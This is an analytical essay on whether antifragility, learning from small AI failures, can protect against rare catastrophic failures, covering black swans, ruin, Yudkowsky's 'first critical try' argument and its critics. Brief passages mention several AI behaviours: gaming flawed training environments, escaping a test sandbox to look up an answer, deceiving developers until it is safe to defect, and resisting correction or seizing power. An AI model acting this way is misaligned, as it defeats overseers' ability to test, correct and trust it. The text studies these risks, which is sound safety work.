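High reliability organizations, such as those that run nuclear plants and air traffic control, offer the best precedent for learning from near misses. Hendrycks points out in his textbook that these organizations usually understand their technology almost completely and that it changes slowly. AI developers have neither advantage. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, and the models in its four incidents had been trained differently, months apart. A lesson about one model may be out of date by the time the next one is ready.

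An organization can also find flaws faster than it fixes them. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Even then, human reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

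## Black swans and failures that allow no second try

People were able to investigate the AI incidents of 2026 afterward. Taleb developed the idea of antifragility with rarer and larger events in mind, and some of those could leave nobody able to learn from them. Jin and Lee recommend antifragility partly as protection against such events, but one step in the argument for it is weak.

### Tail events, the turkey and the lottery

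A tail event is a rare event with a very large effect. Hendrycks illustrates this with a set of events whose impacts run from 0 to 100, with a median of about 3 and a mean of about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 barely moves the median but raises the mean to about 14. The added event has more than twice the impact of all the others combined.

A black swan is a tail event that most people did not foresee. Californians know that a huge earthquake will probably come one day, so it would be a tail event but not a black swan. Hendrycks counts the 2008 financial crisis as a black swan even though a few specialists predicted it.

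Taleb's example of how experience can mislead is a turkey. People feed and shelter it every day until they take it to the slaughterhouse, so all its evidence before then suggests that they are kind. If the turkey estimated its danger from its own past, the estimate would probably be lowest on its last morning.

Even people who know that a disaster is possible may not know its probability well enough to make a decision. Hendrycks imagines a lottery in which a player wins $15 in 99.9% of draws and loses $10,000 in the other 0.1%:

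0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.985

The bet is worth taking on average if the chance of losing is 0.1%, but if the chance is really 0.3%, the player loses an average of $15.045 per play. The break-even point is about 0.15%, and a player needs many plays to learn whether the real risk is above or below it. A run of 300 plays without a loss would happen about 74% of the time at a risk of 0.1% and 41% of the time at 0.3%.

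In his section on black swans, Hendrycks recommends deciding in advance who will meet and organize a response, imagining a wider range of failures, and using red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. His closing advice for the chapter includes releasing new technologies slowly. Of the chapter's safe design principles, he discusses least privilege most fully. The section on black swans never mentions antifragility; the link between the two comes from Taleb and from Jin and Lee.

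### The argument in four premises

Their case depends on four premises:

1. Rare extremes account for most of the total harm.
2. Nobody can forecast those extremes reliably.
3. Testers can find out how a system responds to stress without a forecast.
4. Improvements gained from small stressors carry over to large ones.

If all of these are true, designers can prepare for disasters they cannot predict by exposing a system to many small shocks.

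Rare extreme events account for most of the total damage from some kinds of harm but not others. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, explain the difference by contrasting weight with wealth. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, so one person can't make up most of a crowd's total weight, but one billionaire can hold most of its wealth. They expect harm to behave like wealth when the parts of a system depend on one another, because failures then spread. Hendrycks adds that complex and new systems are more likely to produce black swans. AI is complex, new and increasingly connected, so rare extremes could plausibly dominate its harms, though its history is too short to confirm this.

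Forecasting is difficult but not hopeless. Epidemiologists warned governments for years that they were unprepared for a pandemic. Although they could not predict when it would come, they could tell governments what to buy, and governments that had stocked enough masks and gowns would have avoided some of the shortages of 2020. Governments could have made better use of these warnings without any theory of antifragility.

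Testing without a forecast also works only for dangers that someone has thought of. Taleb and Douady's check on a government budget, for example, does not require the probability of a rise in unemployment, but someone has to think of unemployment first. In the same way, a turkey that tested itself against cold, hunger and foxes would not find out about the danger of slaughter.

The most doubtful premise is that improvements carry over from small stressors to large ones. Antifragile things gain from stress only within a range, and a disaster may lie far outside it. Suppose a village floods a little every spring and improves its drains each time. The drains will probably help in a flood twice as deep, but they will make no difference if the dam upstream bursts. Success against small floods may even have encouraged people to build closer to the river.

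Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Taleb and colleagues point out that economic data had been stable since the 1980s, while financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another. The system coped with small fluctuations, and the calm hid its vulnerability to a failure that could spread from one firm to another.

In *Position*, Jin and Lee argue that learning from small, manageable failures can make systems unusually robust to large ones. They cite projects in which people repeatedly write examples to fool a language model and developers use these to improve it, but they call such projects only partial examples of antifragility. The jailbreak filter in the *Rapid Response* study is better evidence because it improved against unfamiliar attacks. But those attacks were no more powerful than the familiar ones, so the result doesn't show that the filter would withstand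 much more powerful attacks.

The premise that small failures help prevent large ones is most believable when both have the same cause. An AI agent that escapes a test environment to look up an answer may use the same security hole as one that breaks into a hospital's computers. Closing the hole after the first case would prevent the second, even though the harms are very different. A disaster with a new cause has no earlier failure that developers could have learned from.

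### Are black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another and bring gains or losses. Developers work from a distorted version of this model, in which some events look less likely or less harmful than they are. A black swan occurs when the robustness gap, the value lost by relying on the distorted version, is large.

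The best policy in a distorted model can be catastrophic in the real world, but only if the environment has at least three states and two steps. Jin and Lee conclude that black swans are inevitable in any environment rich enough to contain rare disasters.

The theorem does not prove that much. A mapmaker can always draw a map that omits a cliff, but that does not mean every map omits one. Developers with a correct model would have no robustness gap, regardless of the number of states and steps.

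A further result gives a minimum size for the gap, under certain conditions. Suppose that a trucking company's model values a mountain route at $103 a trip and a coastal route at $100. The model ignores landslides, so the mountain route is really worth only $93, an error of $10. The coastal route is truly the best, and the model misjudges its value by at most $2, so it is worth at least $98. The company takes the mountain route because it looks $3 better, and loses at least $5 a trip:

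10 − (2 + 3) = 5

The gap is at least the error about the chosen policy, minus both the error about the best policy and the chosen policy's apparent advantage. This guarantee can disappear as the error about the chosen policy shrinks. If the company learned enough about landslides to reduce its error from $10 to $4, the formula would give −1, which guarantees nothing. A gap of $5 is also not necessarily a catastrophe.

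Jin and Lee add two arguments from experience. Experts disagree about extreme risks from AI, so at least one camp must be wrong. Researchers also keep discovering attacks that most of the field had considered unlikely or impractical, such as backdoors hidden in a model during training. Both are good reasons to expect that developers' models of the world are incomplete, but they don't show that every omission is disastrous. Jin and Lee also give newly discovered jailbreaks as an example of a black swan, but most don't meet Hendrycks's definition, since developers expect them and few do great harm.

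The more modest claim that developers of complex AI should expect some serious surprises is easier to defend. But it supports antifragility only if people survive them.

### Ruin

Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover, so nobody can use the lesson. If a system has a 1% risk of ruin each time it is exposed to a danger, its chance of surviving 100 exposures is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and that chance keeps falling toward zero as exposures continue.

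Now suppose the system learns enough from each exposure it survives to halve the risk of the next. The risks are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98%. Learning greatly improves the odds, but half of the total risk comes from the first exposure, before the system has learned anything.

A system also may not learn fast enough to halve its risk with each exposure. If each exposure reduced the risk by only a hundredth of its current level, starting with a drop from 1% to 0.99%, the chance of long-run survival would be about 37%, even though the system improved every time. Survival is weak evidence of how fast a system is learning, because at a constant risk of 1% per exposure, about three in five systems would survive 50 exposures without learning anything.

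Taleb does not recommend learning by trial and error when ruin is possible. He and his colleagues argue that people can accept a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin, survive it, and accept another for the same reason, until one of these risks destroys everything. People usually prepare for disasters only after one has happened, which Taleb and his colleagues say "guarantees extinction" when the disaster is ruin.

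Their alternative is a version of the precautionary principle. If an action may cause severe, irreversible harm that spreads across society or the planet, the people proposing it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local and allow recovery. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops on these grounds, but regard the harm from nuclear energy as more limited and better understood.

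Taleb and colleagues argue in part that ruin is an effectively infinite loss, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But a technology that might cause a global catastrophe might also prevent one, and if both possibilities are given infinite weight, the argument can't settle whether to use it. They partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, because life has survived natural variation for billions of years. It is still difficult to judge which new technologies carry a real risk of ruin. The case for caution doesn't depend on infinite losses, since a large enough finite loss also justifies a high standard of proof.

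Hendrycks warns against a related mistake, the delay fallacy, which is putting off precautions until more information arrives. Waiting makes sense when new observations are likely to be informative, but with rare disasters, most observations are of ordinary events that reveal little about the danger, and people remain exposed while they wait. A company that plans to fix each AI failure as it appears could make this mistake if it treats a long run of small failures as preparation for a large one. Postponing the release of a dangerous system is different because it reduces exposure while people learn.

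### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that developers must align superhuman AI, or get it to pursue the goals they intend, on the first critical try. That is the first time people run a system able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot correct their methods after a fatal error.

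Yudkowsky thinks alignment would be solvable with a century of unlimited retries. He objects to relying on weaker systems because lessons from them may not carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this reliance to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. An AI that would deceive its developers if it could get away with it has a reason to behave well until it can. A patch that suppressed a problem in a weak model might also fail in a stronger one with more options.

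He also draws on spaceflight. NASA's engineers had learned a lot from earlier probes, but not enough to prevent the loss of the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapor that leaked through a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. Tests on Earth could not exactly reproduce those conditions.

The loss of the Viking 1 lander is even more relevant to adaptive systems. The lander was designed to receive software updates on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its aging battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An AI model that changes itself could similarly become unable to accept corrections, or start to resist them.

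### Learning before the stakes are high

Critics reply that most of the learning can happen before the critical try. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) points out that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that tries to seize power. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had practiced in similar conditions with less at stake. Carlsmith recognizes that the central worry is whether such practice is possible with AI. Developers could also try to ensure that no single AI system is ever able to take over the world, which would remove one version of the critical try.

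In the discussion beneath *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot. Sam Marks, another researcher, suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Several participants conclude that the two sides mainly disagree about how much of this learning will transfer. Yudkowsky accepts that the learning helps but doubts it will be enough.

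In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. He objects that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares dwell on accidents in reactors and spacecraft and leave out the many that worked. This is a fair complaint about their examples, but a good record does not rule out disaster, as with Taleb's turkey, which is fed every day until it is slaughtered. One reader answered that even if AI improves gradually, people must still move from systems whose failures they can observe to systems whose failures would kill them.

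OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once thought of human-level AI as a sudden break, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It has therefore made gradual progress central to its strategy, releasing systems in stages to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

OpenAI has since reported a case in which this seemed to work. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI gave a model built for long tasks to a limited group inside the company and saw failures that its tests had missed. It paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use.

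This is evidence that lessons can carry over from small failures to ordinary service. It is much weaker evidence that they carry over to an AI that could prevent people from correcting it. Progress may also be too fast for this method. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly accelerates technological change, the world will by default have no time for slow trial and error.

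Critics also dispute where OpenAI places the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company's 2025 statement favors releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. The precautionary principle would instead require evidence of safety. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that the plan rests on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should take responsibility for proving. OpenAI had earlier promised, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, to change its approach significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it would be difficult for the company to recognize that point before passing it.

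Gradual deployment can help find faults whose consequences people can survive, but it is a poor reason to run a system whose first serious failure might be fatal.

### A climb to Armageddon

Safety measures could even make the first serious failure worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

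Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious failure, which they suggest defining as any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide the safety measures.

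Whether a safety measure reduces expected deaths depends partly on how certain failure remains. Suppose AI without the measure is sure to have a failure that kills 10,000 people, while any failure with the measure would come later and kill 100,000. The measure multiplies deaths by ten if failure remains certain, but lowers expected deaths to 5,000 if it cuts the chance of ever failing to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this much, because it depends on fallible people and devices and each step toward perfection is harder than the last.

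Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that some harm is irreversible, and that measures meant to limit damage may also postpone failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that measures that help both to prevent failure and to limit its damage could be worthwhile, like handles fixed to the rock that a climber could use to avoid a fall or to slow one.

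It may also be a mistake to look only at the first failure. In another example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first successful attack kills 15 times as many people, but 2,000 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the later attacks are certain. They doubt that later AI failures are that certain, and note that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

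A reader of the paper on LessWrong objected that the main safety measure Yudkowsky and others propose is to pause or halt AI development, which, unlike chalk, would stop the climb. The paper's argument gives no reason to oppose a pause, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence.

The reply closest to antifragility is that a climber learns something from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so repetition only adds to the harm. This doesn't follow if the lessons of one fall make later climbs safer. But she may not survive a high first fall, so learning is not a reason to prefer one, and small falls may teach her enough. She can take those on an indoor wall with mats beneath it, so nobody needs to refuse her chalk on the mountain, though the mountain may still require skills that the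 wall didn't.
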